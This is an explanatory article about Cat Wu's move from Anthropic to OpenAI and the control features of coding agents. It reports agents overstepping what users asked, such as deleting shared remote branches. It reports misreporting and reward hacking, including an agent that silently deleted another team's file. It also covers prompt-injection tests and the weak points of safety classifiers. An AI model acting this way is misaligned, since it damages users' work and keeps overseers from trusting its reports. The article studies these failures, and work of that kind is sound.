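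Testing on employees has a similar weakness, because a feature can pass by suiting people who work at an AI company. Anthropic's staff know what the models are good at, and they may be able to ask the team that made a confusing feature for help. Before the 2025 launch, staff were much more enthusiastic about Claude Code than outside testers were.

### What depends on having the models

Most of Wu's method would work at any software company. With whatever models it can buy, a team can make prototypes, show them at meetings, measure who keeps using them and delete old instructions.

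Wu's team met Anthropic's researchers often to discuss what the coming models would be able to do, so it could choose unfinished features with some idea of when they might start to work. It could also run its evals on a new model and adjust the prompt before customers had either. Wu's colleague Jess Yan had a similar advantage with a product for running agents on Anthropic's servers. In *Product development in the agentic era*, Yan described building prototypes on unreleased versions of the company's developer interface and changing its design several times as a result.

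An outside company may see a model early, but the supplier decides when, and the outside company has much less influence over training. A better model could also make its whole product unnecessary, not just the workarounds. Wu would have faced both problems at Cursor. At OpenAI she again works for a company that trains its own models, although what she learned about Claude's particular behavior may not apply to them.

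OpenAI had also adopted at least one of her practices before she arrived. Willison noted in July that OpenAI recommended shorter prompts with fewer examples for GPT-5.6. In a sample of OpenAI's coding tests, such prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 percent and cut token use by 41 to 66 percent.

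## How coding agents keep their users in control

Wu wants agents at OpenAI to save people time and leave them in control. These aims conflict whenever an agent has to decide whether to ask before acting. If it never asks, it can do serious damage before anyone notices.

In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked Claude to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work in a project's version history. Claude listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

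That user could have stayed in control in four ways. Claude Code could have shown the delete command and waited for approval. The user could have set a limit beforehand, such as forbidding deletions on the server. They could have stopped Claude partway or restored the branches afterwards. They could also have checked the finished job closely enough to understand what Claude had removed.

Claude Code and Codex both offer all four, in different proportions. Wu had published no design for OpenAI's agents by early December 2026, so her preference is unclear.

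### Prompts, rules and plans

For its first eighteen months, Claude Code relied mainly on permission prompts. By default, it required the user's approval for every file change and terminal command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). That setting is still available as Manual mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends for sensitive work. In this mode, Claude can read files freely but needs approval for most edits, commands and network requests.

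Users can reduce permission prompts by writing rules. If a programmer allows the command that runs the project's tests, Claude can run them repeatedly without asking. An "ask" rule brings up a prompt every time. A "deny" rule blocks the action, even in the mode that skips nearly all other checks.

Users can also tell Claude not to do something, such as publish its changes. But Claude Code may lose that instruction when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any restriction that must hold.

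In plan mode, Claude explores the project and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the user accepts it. The user can rewrite parts of the plan or send it back with comments. In a plan for the old branches, Claude might have written "delete these twelve branches from the server", which would have given the user a good chance to spot the misunderstanding. Codex has a read-only setting that people can use for planning.

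However, a plan may not cover what the agent should do if a step fails, and the user still has to decide whether to approve each edit or let the agent make edits without asking.

### Sandboxes

Codex runs in a sandbox by default. As of May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex could read files, make edits and run commands inside the project folder on a user's computer without asking. The operating system blocked it from changing files elsewhere or using the internet, and Codex had to ask the user before going beyond those limits. In the cloud version, Codex worked in an isolated container that was offline by default, and OpenAI's software removed passwords and keys before the agent started.

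Claude Code also has a sandbox for terminal commands, but users have to turn it on.

The limits of a sandbox stay the same when the user is tired or the agent has a plausible reason for an exception. But they are crude. An agent that can't leave the project folder can still ruin the project, and one with no internet access can't download a harmless library the task needs.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Codex needed to leave its sandbox for 720 of them, or about one in fourteen. If a person had to approve all of those, a long background job would keep stopping, often for something as minor as fetching a web page.

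OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox to cover their common safe tasks. Adjusting it takes some work, and the right limits differ from project to project.

### Automated review

Both companies now offer a second AI model that judges risky actions in place of the user. OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026, but in May Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default. Anthropic introduced its version, auto mode, in March. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In September, Enterprise customers and people who paid through the developer interface still started in Manual mode.

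Codex users usually started with a sandbox and decided for themselves whether the agent could act outside it, while most Claude Code subscribers started without a sandbox and let a model decide which actions to allow.

In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's rules. It then lets Claude read files and edit those in the project folder, with a few exceptions. Most other actions, including terminal commands, go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. By default the classifier blocks actions such as sending secrets to an outside service, changing a live system, or permanently destroying files that existed before the session. When blocked, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

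The classifier receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. It left out the results because they might contain hostile text from a web page or file. As a result, the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs. For example, if Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the name or guessed it.

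Codex's reviewer checks only actions that need approval, such as requests to leave the sandbox. It would not check a command that destroyed work inside the project folder, but Claude Code's classifier would.

Anthropic tested the spring version of its classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. A quick first check wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6 percent of the harmful ones. A slower second check reviewed whatever the first had flagged and cut the false alarms to 0.4 percent. It also cleared some harmful actions the first check had caught, which raised the overall miss rate to 17 percent, about nine of the 52.

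In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A vague request to tidy something up can sound like permission to delete it. Wu predicted that agents would set up automations without being asked, which would make approval harder to judge because the classifier would have no request to compare the action with.

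Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3 percent of similar cases of overreach. Their cases were synthetic, so the figure does not show that Codex had the better reviewer. They also found that testers could mislead the reviewer in some cases, and warned against treating it as a guarantee of security.

Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the products' resistance to prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an agent will read. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each in July. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 percent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

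Most of that gap probably came from the models themselves. When Trajectory Labs ran both agents without these checks, attacks succeeded 0.09 percent of the time against Claude and 19.03 percent against GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex's sandbox and reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. The test left out protections that both companies build into their browser tools. OpenAI had updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results, and has since released newer models.

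### Do people read the prompts?

The main argument for replacing permission prompts is that approving them becomes a formality. Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of prompts in figures Anthropic published in the spring, and 97 percent in its August figures. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off altogether. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of Codex users wrote rules that allowed far more than any one task was likely to need.

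A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 97 of 100 requests are safe, a user who reads every word should approve those 97.

Anthropic also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the company running the study replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change.

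Fatigue is a good explanation for that decline. The overall rate is harder to apply to ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Someone facing a command that would delete their company's customer records might be more careful. The dangerous commands were also obvious, which may have helped the classifier too.

Anthropic found a smaller difference in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged and had a model grade them for harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and those doing riskier work may have been more likely to choose manual approval.

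Prompts could still be useful if there were fewer of them and each concerned a bigger decision. Users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans but only 3 percent of its requests for individual permissions. This suggests that they read the plans, but not that they are good at spotting danger in them, since users probably rejected many plans because they wanted a different design.

Anthropic conceded in the spring that auto mode was arguably a step backward for users who carefully check individual actions, and in August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. For everyone else, auto mode should be compared with how they actually behave after the fiftieth approval prompt.

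Both companies have a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts, since an agent that stops less often can do more work. Anthropic said that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25 percent more code changes. Nearly all the evidence for automated review comes from the companies that sell it, although Anthropic's commercial interest does not make its safety figures wrong.

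### Two hundred actions

To compare the methods, suppose an agent takes 200 actions to finish a job and two are harmful: it deletes unsaved work inside the project folder and sends a confidential file to a public website. Fourteen of the actions, including the upload, require it to leave the sandbox, which is close to the proportion in OpenAI's count.

Suppose also that a user who sees a harmful request refuses it 13.6 percent of the time, as in Anthropic's experiment, and never refuses a harmless one. An automated reviewer checks all 200 actions, misses 17 percent of the harmful ones and blocks 0.4 percent of the others. Over many such jobs, the averages would be:

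| Method | Times the user has to respond | Harmful actions that get through | Harmless actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User approves every action | 200 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Sandbox, with the user approving exceptions | 14 | 1.86 | 0 |
| Sandbox, with no exceptions | 0 | 1 | 13 |
| Automated reviewer for every action | 0 to 2.5 | 0.34 | 0.8 |

A user who is asked to approve every action answers 200 prompts and stops very little. With a sandbox, the user answers only 14 prompts and usually approves the upload. The deletion always goes through because it happens inside the project folder. A sandbox with no exceptions stops the upload every time, but it also blocks 13 harmless actions that the job may need. The reviewer never interrupts the user if the agent always finds another way after a block, and interrupts about 2.5 times if the agent always stops to ask.

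Asking the user to approve each action would stop more harmful actions than the reviewer does only if the user caught more than 83 percent of them. A very careful person who caught 95 percent would let through 0.1 harmful actions on average, but would have to stay that careful for 200 prompts.

How well the sandbox works depends heavily on where the harm happens. A sandbox with no exceptions would stop both harmful actions if they reached outside the project, but neither if they stayed inside it. Adding the reviewer to that sandbox would reduce the expected number of harmful actions in the original example to 0.17, because the sandbox would block the upload and the reviewer would usually catch the deletion. Claude Code lets users combine the two, though the 13 harmless actions would still be a problem.

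These figures are rough because the error rates come from different tests and the reviewer's miss rate is based on only 52 cases. The example also doesn't account for Claude Code's classifier skipping routine reads and edits. The two harms are unequal too, since the user may be able to recover the deleted work from a backup, but nobody can reliably take back a file that strangers have already downloaded.

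### Stopping an agent and undoing its work

Programmers can reverse an agent's changes more easily than most office workers can, because Git and Claude Code both let them go back to an earlier version of their work. Codex recommends free editing only in folders with a version history. By default, its sandbox protects that history from changes, so a bad edit is less likely to destroy the record needed to reverse it. Before Claude runs a command that could discard unsaved changes, Claude Code checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier.

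Most mistakes that people report are recoverable. Reward Hacking in the Wild's collection of public posts about misbehaving agents, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, lists 3,607 incidents. An AI model rated about 79 percent as causing minor harm or none, and 3.4 percent as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often agents cause harm.

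Users can undo an agent's action only if it leaves something to restore. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers used Claude to classify nearly a million actions that agents had taken through the company's developer interface. About 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took a thousand actions would take about eight irreversible ones.

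In the same study, published before auto mode existed, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. Yet the experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

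Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how people supervise agents. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let Claude work and interrupt it when something goes wrong. On this view, a person can be in control without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

Interruptions may reflect careful supervision, but they are an imperfect sign of it. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 percent, was to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. Another 17 percent were because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive. None of the common reasons Anthropic listed was specifically to prevent harm. An agent that does not stop for approval may also work longer in each turn, which gives the user more time to interrupt.

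The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures covered people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may therefore reflect heavy use rather than experience.

Claude can also stop to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions can prevent misunderstandings like the one that led to the deleted branches. But auto mode encourages Claude to continue without asking, unless the user's instructions call for questions. The August change of default may therefore have removed some useful questions along with the tedious ones.

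Users can interrupt an agent only if they are watching it. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode, and its engineers have code changes to review in the morning, so their main chance to control the work comes after the agents have finished.

### Understanding the finished work

Programmers usually propose a change through a pull request, which lets colleagues review it before it is added to the shared code. Coding agents can produce pull requests much faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, a period in which Claude Code became the company's main AI coding tool.

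The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39 to 21 percent, while approvals without comment stayed at around half. This resembles what happened to Anthropic's testers as the number of prompts grew, although a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add.

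Quality did not drop suddenly. The share of changes that the company later reversed declined slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues warned that these measures could miss problems that develop slowly, such as code becoming harder to maintain. They studied one company, which was keen on AI and did not limit what its programmers could spend on the tools, so results may differ elsewhere.

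When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same person in the same month, the AI-written ones were about as likely to receive human review and attracted slightly more comments. A lack of time to review any code fits these results better than a tendency to neglect code because AI wrote it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar evidence from pull requests at 224 other organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Throughout the period, people reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it. Comments per thousand lines fell for both types of change.

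Reduced human review is a bigger problem if agents sometimes misrepresent what they have done. The safety classifiers in Claude Code and Codex mainly screen for dangerous actions, but an agent can do a job dishonestly without taking one. For example, it might score well on an automated check without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The security company Gray Swan tests agents for cheating with 25 scenarios in 11 settings and repeats each version five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються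 шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

These percentages show that the choice of model can matter a great deal, but not how often the models cheat in everyday work, because Gray Swan wrote the scenarios. Even a low rate is awkward for users, because a dishonest result can look like a good one. In one scenario that Faisal described, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Anyone who checked only the amount of free space would have thought the job had gone well.

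## OpenAI's Core Products group and the job Wu took

OpenAI formed its Core Products group in May 2026, less than six months before Wu joined it. Soon before that, a senior executive had warned staff that the company was doing too many things at once while Anthropic won over programmers and businesses. Anthropic had done so largely with Claude Code and Cowork, the two products Wu managed, so OpenAI set up the group partly in response to her work.

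### The "side quests" speech

Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told a company-wide meeting in spring 2026, "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," according to Quartz, citing The Wall Street Journal. She called Anthropic's recent gains a "wake-up call" and said OpenAI had to "nail productivity", particularly for business customers. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were already choosing which projects to cut back.

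OpenAI ran the video generator Sora and a web browser called Atlas, and was also working on hardware and on shopping features for ChatGPT. Sora's app had reached first place in Apple's App Store and then lost its audience. Former OpenAI employees said computing power moved unpredictably from team to team. The Sora group was part of research, although it ran one of the company's most visible products.

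Wu had used the same phrase approvingly for prototypes her colleagues built in an afternoon, which were easy to discard. Sora was a public product that needed a lot of computing power, so OpenAI had to run it at full scale before learning that people would stop using it.

OpenAI faced other pressures besides Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* reports that Altman had declared a "code red" the previous December over ChatGPT itself. By mid-May the company had shut Sora, shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT and halted its OpenAI for Science programme. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said on a podcast that the company's computing power was "not enough for even a personal assistant and the Codex line." The Next Web also pointed to OpenAI's plans to go public, since investors can follow one platform more easily than a collection of apps.

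The shortage of computing power is a good reason to combine product teams even without a strong competitor. If ChatGPT and Codex have separate leaders, each will ask for more chips, and someone above them will have to settle every dispute.

### The May reorganisation

Simo went on medical leave in early April, and Brockman temporarily took over product strategy. OpenAI made his product role permanent in May, and he kept his responsibility for data centres and other infrastructure.

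Brockman wrote in a memo that WIRED obtained that OpenAI would "merge ChatGPT and Codex into one unified agentic experience for all", The Next Web reported.

Thibault Sottiaux, who had led Codex, took charge of core products and the platform, bringing ChatGPT, Codex and the developer interface into one organisation. Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT while it grew to hundreds of millions of users, moved to products for businesses. Ashley Alexander took charge of consumer products, according to 钛媒体.

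OpenAI put the head of Codex in charge of ChatGPT and moved ChatGPT's previous head elsewhere. That fits a plan to make ChatGPT more like Codex.

In the new structure, Turley and Alexander are each responsible for one kind of customer, while Sottiaux's group makes the product that both kinds use. A hospital, for example, might want a permanent record of every file an agent has opened, while a student might never look at one. Turley would presumably argue for the record and Alexander for a simpler screen, but the same agent has to serve both customers. Wu works with all three leaders, so she will probably be involved in many of these disagreements. OpenAI has not explained how it settles them.

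### Merging ChatGPT and Codex

In May, OpenAI planned to extend Codex to office tasks first and then merge ChatGPT and Atlas into it. The first large step was the July 9 release of ChatGPT Work, an agent for jobs such as analysing a budget or preparing slides. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) describes the agent as having Codex technology built in. By then, more than a million people were already using Codex for things other than software.

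ChatGPT Work connects to email, calendars, shared files and workplace chat. It splits a large job into steps and can work on it for hours. One early user, the software company Zapier, had it trace thousands of sales leads a month through several systems, find where follow-ups had broken down and produce a weekly summary for executives. Users can also schedule a task to run every Monday, or whenever new customer feedback arrives.

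On the same day, OpenAI merged its desktop apps. An update turned the Codex app into the new ChatGPT app, with separate sections for Chat, Work and Codex, and the old ChatGPT app became "ChatGPT Classic". OpenAI also began to retire Atlas, moving its functions into a browser inside the new app and an extension for Chrome.

Codex was already available on phones by then. OpenAI said in July that projects on a user's computer would "remain accessible" through the ChatGPT mobile app. OpenAI therefore did not need Wu to pass on what she had learned from Claude Code's users about working from a phone.

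After OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT Work to the GPT-6 models, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work* listed the product for every plan on desktop computers, but still only for paid and education plans on the web and on phones. This limited how many ChatGPT users could try an agent. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the total number of users at 1.2 billion a week.

At the same September conference, OpenAI introduced "dots", which it described as always-on agents. A dot can keep working on a project by itself, and businesses can create specialist ones. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them a "proactive assistant", which is close to what Wu had predicted in May for Claude, and puts its sections on permissions and approvals under the heading "You're always in control".

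OpenAI had also used similar language about ChatGPT Work in July, so Wu's stated aim of keeping users in control matched what the company was already telling customers. Her aim is weak evidence that she joined to change OpenAI's direction, though she may have her own views on what control requires.

### One allowance, and perhaps one mode

In the last week of October, it also emerged that Plus, Pro and Business subscribers would have a single allowance for advanced features in ChatGPT and Codex from December, measured in tokens, according to 钛媒体. News also emerged that week that OpenAI had emailed some customers to say it would test a combination of Chat and Work with a small group in the coming weeks. OpenAI had said in July that ChatGPT Work followed Codex's usage structure, so it had already begun to measure use of the two products in the same way.

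Suppose a subscriber has 100 units a month for ChatGPT and another 100 for Codex. A programmer might run out of Codex units halfway through the month and leave most of the ChatGPT units unused. A shared allowance of 200 would let the programmer spend those units on Codex, but a single long coding job could then use up what the programmer was saving for research in ChatGPT. Combining the allowances can also make a cut harder to notice, and a shared allowance of 150 would leave some people worse off. Subscribers need to know how big the new allowance is and, before starting a job, roughly how much it will use.

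Combining Chat and Work is a harder problem. A person who opens Work now has already shown that they want something done. If both share one box, the system has to infer this from the request, and "Can you help with these receipts?" could mean that the person wants advice on organising them or wants the agent to do it. If the agent acts too readily, it may rearrange a folder when the person only wanted suggestions. If it always asks first, people may find the combined version slower than the two separate ones.

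Anthropic merged chat and Cowork in September, while OpenAI still had Chat and Work in separate sections of one app. Wu was responsible for Cowork until the end of October, so she had probably just worked on the kind of merger that OpenAI was about to test, although her part in Anthropic's merger is not public.

### Why agents strain Git

In the week Wu announced her move, OpenAI also had news about how programmers store their code. Most programmers use Git, which keeps a project's files and the record of every change to them in a repository. Each programmer normally has a full copy of it.

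To make a change, a programmer starts a branch, edits some files and saves the result as a commit. They then push the branch, which uploads it to a server the team shares. Automated tests download the code and run. If the change passes and a colleague approves it, someone merges the branch into the main version, and everybody else fetches the update.

A basic Git server is easy to set up because, as Cursor explained in an article on hosting Git, a repository on a server is the same kind of thing as a repository on a laptop. Hosting gets harder at scale. One engineer with ten agents may have ten branches in progress, and each agent may push several times before it finishes. Every push can start a new round of tests, and each round needs a copy of the code. GitHub has the same problem, and Celenza (2026) warned in *Building Git infrastructure for agent-scale development* that the growing number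 of writes could add stress to systems that all of its repositories depend on.

Nesbitt (2026) reported in *This Week in Source Control* that GitHub recorded 1.4 billion commits by people and agents in April 2026 and 7.4 billion in September. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. The September figure appears to be from its busiest day, since a chart that Willison adapted from the article peaks at 30,401 merges on September 9 and shows about 17,000 a day earlier that month.

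### Pando

OpenAI addressed this problem with Pando, a system for storing its engineers' code. In *Scaling Git at OpenAI*, published on November 2, OpenAI (2026) wrote that demands on its main repository had grown at a "staggering pace" over the past year.

Pando saves time mainly by keeping branches separate. If one agent pushes a fix for dates and another pushes a new login page, neither has to wait for the other. Two pushes interfere with each other only when they change the same branch. The drawback, Nesbitt explained, is that someone who reads several branches at once may see them as they stood at slightly different moments. This rarely matters to an agent working on one branch, but a tool that compares many branches has to allow for it.

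Git sends code in compressed bundles called packfiles, and a server commonly assembles a new one for each download. Pando avoids this repeated work by reusing the bundle from the original push, usually sending it from a nearby cache. Half of these bundles are smaller than 20 kibibytes, about the size of a short text document.

OpenAI says this cut median push latency, the time an ordinary push takes, by nearly 80 percent. InfoQ's *OpenAI Scales Git for Coding Agents with Pando* (2026) credits both the separate handling of branches and the reuse of packfiles. The figure does not show how much the slower half of pushes improved.

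Making pushes five times faster speeds up an agent's whole job by much less. If an agent spends twenty minutes writing and testing code and pushes five times, at ten seconds each, Pando would cut the total push time from fifty seconds to about ten and shorten the whole job by about 3 percent. The bigger benefit is probably that the server can handle far more agents before they start to delay one another.

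Pando had been handling real work since April, according to *OpenAI Pando* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum. One engineer designed it, a team of agents wrote it with Codex, and it went from design to use in ten weeks. OpenAI has published improvements to Git but has not released Pando, so Codex customers can't use it to store their code.

Anthropic went further and replaced Git altogether. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reports that seven people built its system, Scion, and that the company finished moving to it within five months. OpenAI took less time, but it changed the server and let its engineers keep the commands and tools they knew, while Anthropic had to move everyone to a new system. OpenAI's approach would be easier to turn into a product, because most of its customers already use Git.

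### What Pierre adds to Codex

Pierre, the startup that OpenAI agreed to buy on November 4, already sells its Code Storage service to other companies. *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that one customer, the AI company Lovable, cut its code retrieval time by about 70 percent.

Pierre also makes two free tools that were already part of Codex. Trees displays a project's folders in a sidebar and marks files that have recently changed. Diffs highlights the lines an agent has added or removed, and lets a reviewer correct a line on the spot. OpenAI said that anyone who had reviewed a change in the Codex app had used Pierre's work.

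Codex did not yet include Code Storage, although 吕 reported that it was part of Codex too. According to the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement (2026), the company would build the service's functions into Codex after the purchase closed, and existing customers could keep using the service in the meantime. The deal needed regulators' approval, and the two companies would operate separately until then.

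Pierre was the latest of several purchases related to Codex. In March OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Astral, which makes popular Python tools. In June it added Ona, whose technology runs agents in a cloud environment that the customer controls. OpenAI said then that Codex's most valuable work was starting to take hours or days. Together the three companies cover much of the work around writing code: setting up and checking a project, running an agent on it, and storing and reviewing the result.

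GitHub does much of this now. It belongs to Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Deutscher noted that observers saw the Pierre deal as a move against GitHub. OpenAI describes its plan as adapting existing Git workflows to agents and has not said it wants to replace GitHub. Still, if a team can store code in Codex, have agents change it there and review the changes in the same window, it has fewer reasons to use GitHub.

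### What Wu probably decides

OpenAI has not published a description of Wu's job, so this section infers what it involves from her title, her colleagues and the group's plans.

A manager at a shipping company might tell ChatGPT to "sort out the late invoices before Friday". The manager could want a list of unpaid invoices, draft reminders, or for ChatGPT to send the reminders. Someone at OpenAI has to decide which of these ChatGPT should assume and when it should ask. That is an ordinary product management question, and it belongs to Core Products because the answer affects both consumers and businesses.

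The same request raises other questions. If the agent has to read 3,000 emails, it may use a large part of the manager's monthly allowance, so the product could show an estimate first. The company may want its administrator to decide who can send emails automatically, which would involve Turley. The agent might also write a small program to match payments with invoices, and ChatGPT could either hide it or open it in Codex for a programmer to check. Wu would probably have a strong say in all of this, while Sottiaux's engineers would judge what was possible and Brockman could overrule any of them.

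She may also have to remove products or features. By the autumn, OpenAI had Chat, Work, Codex, Scheduled Tasks and dots. The last two both let an agent work while the user is away, so a new customer could easily wonder which to choose. Wu's team at Anthropic regularly deleted features and instructions that better models had made unnecessary. But most of this was in a tool for programmers, who are used to software that changes every week. People who have used ChatGPT for everyday tasks for years may be much less happy with even small changes.

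She will also learn less about an audience like that by testing features on colleagues first, as she did at Anthropic. But nearly all of OpenAI's teams, including finance and sales, were using ChatGPT Work or Codex by July, so she can test on non-programmers too.

### Her first weeks

By early December 2026, Wu had not publicly announced a product or feature of her own at OpenAI, which is unsurprising after about a month. Her title also makes her contribution hard to see from outside, because product managers usually share credit for a release with the engineers who built it. In this group, Sottiaux, Turley and Alexander may each present the release as well.

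Wu could not have helped create ChatGPT Work, dots or the merged desktop app, which all came out while she was at Anthropic, or the shared allowance, which OpenAI settled on before she announced her move. The trial of Chat and Work together is the earliest change she could plausibly have influenced, because OpenAI planned to run it in the weeks after she arrived. OpenAI decided on the trial without her, but she could still help judge the results.

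## Claude Code and Codex as competitors

When Wu changed companies, Anthropic was earning more than OpenAI, and Claude Code was probably earning more than Codex. But OpenAI's agents had been growing faster since the summer, and the company said more than 35 million people used them every week. OpenAI may have been ahead in growth in the months before Wu joined, though Anthropic published no comparable user numbers.

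### Claude Code's revenue

Anthropic last published a separate revenue figure for Claude Code in February 2026. The product's run-rate revenue was above $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). A run-rate is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so Claude Code was bringing in a little over $200 million a month. It made up about 18 percent of Anthropic's total run-rate of $14 billion.

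That figure was soon out of date, but people kept repeating it. PitchBook (2026), which researches private companies, still gave the run-rate as $2.5 billion "and growing" in a second-quarter analysis. The run-rate had passed $10 billion by the end of April, according to 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), and in June it passed $14 billion.

Growth then nearly stopped for most of July. TickerTrends, a data-tracking service independent of both companies, estimated the run-rate at $14.26 billion on July 6, $14.35 billion three weeks later, and $15.12 billion on August 10. Anthropic has not confirmed these estimates, but unless they are far too high, $2.5 billion is too low a figure for the summer.

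TickerTrends reported that Claude Code grew by 5.2 percent and Codex by 20.8 percent over the four weeks to August 10. Most of Claude Code's increase came in the last week. The comparison depends a good deal on the dates, because Claude Code grew by only about 1.7 percent over the four weeks to August 3.

The same increase in revenue is also a larger percentage for the smaller product. Codex was growing four times as fast as Claude Code, so it was adding more dollars only if it already had more than a quarter of Claude Code's revenue. It probably did, based on business spending figures from September.

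### A slower quarter at Anthropic

The two companies' total revenues are better documented than those of their coding agents. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue exceeded OpenAI's for the first time, $11.6 billion to $6.7 billion, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). At the end of July, Anthropic's run-rate was about $65 billion and OpenAI's was just over $40 billion. If TickerTrends was right, Claude Code made up nearly a quarter of Anthropic's total.

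Anthropic updated its stock market filing in early November with results for the third quarter. Revenue was $17.0 billion, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Growth slowed to 47 percent, after revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million.

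Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI that quarter. He wrote that people disliked several of its Opus models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer, and expected growth to pick up by the end of the year. 凤凰网 attributed Claude Code's slowdown in July to Anthropic having already won over the programmers who were easiest to convert.

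Anthropic's growth may instead have slowed because it was short of computing power. It told investors that customers wanted more than it had, and the $5 billion it spent on short-term computing in the third quarter fits this explanation. If Anthropic was turning work away, its slower growth does not show that customers preferred a competitor such as Codex. But it could have been short of chips and also lost customers in the same quarter.

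OpenAI was also short of capacity. Traffic reached about twice its previous peak within 48 hours of GPT-5.6's release in July, according to 董 in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. OpenAI reduced the model's context window from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, partly because the larger window had caused unexpected charges.

### What different users spend

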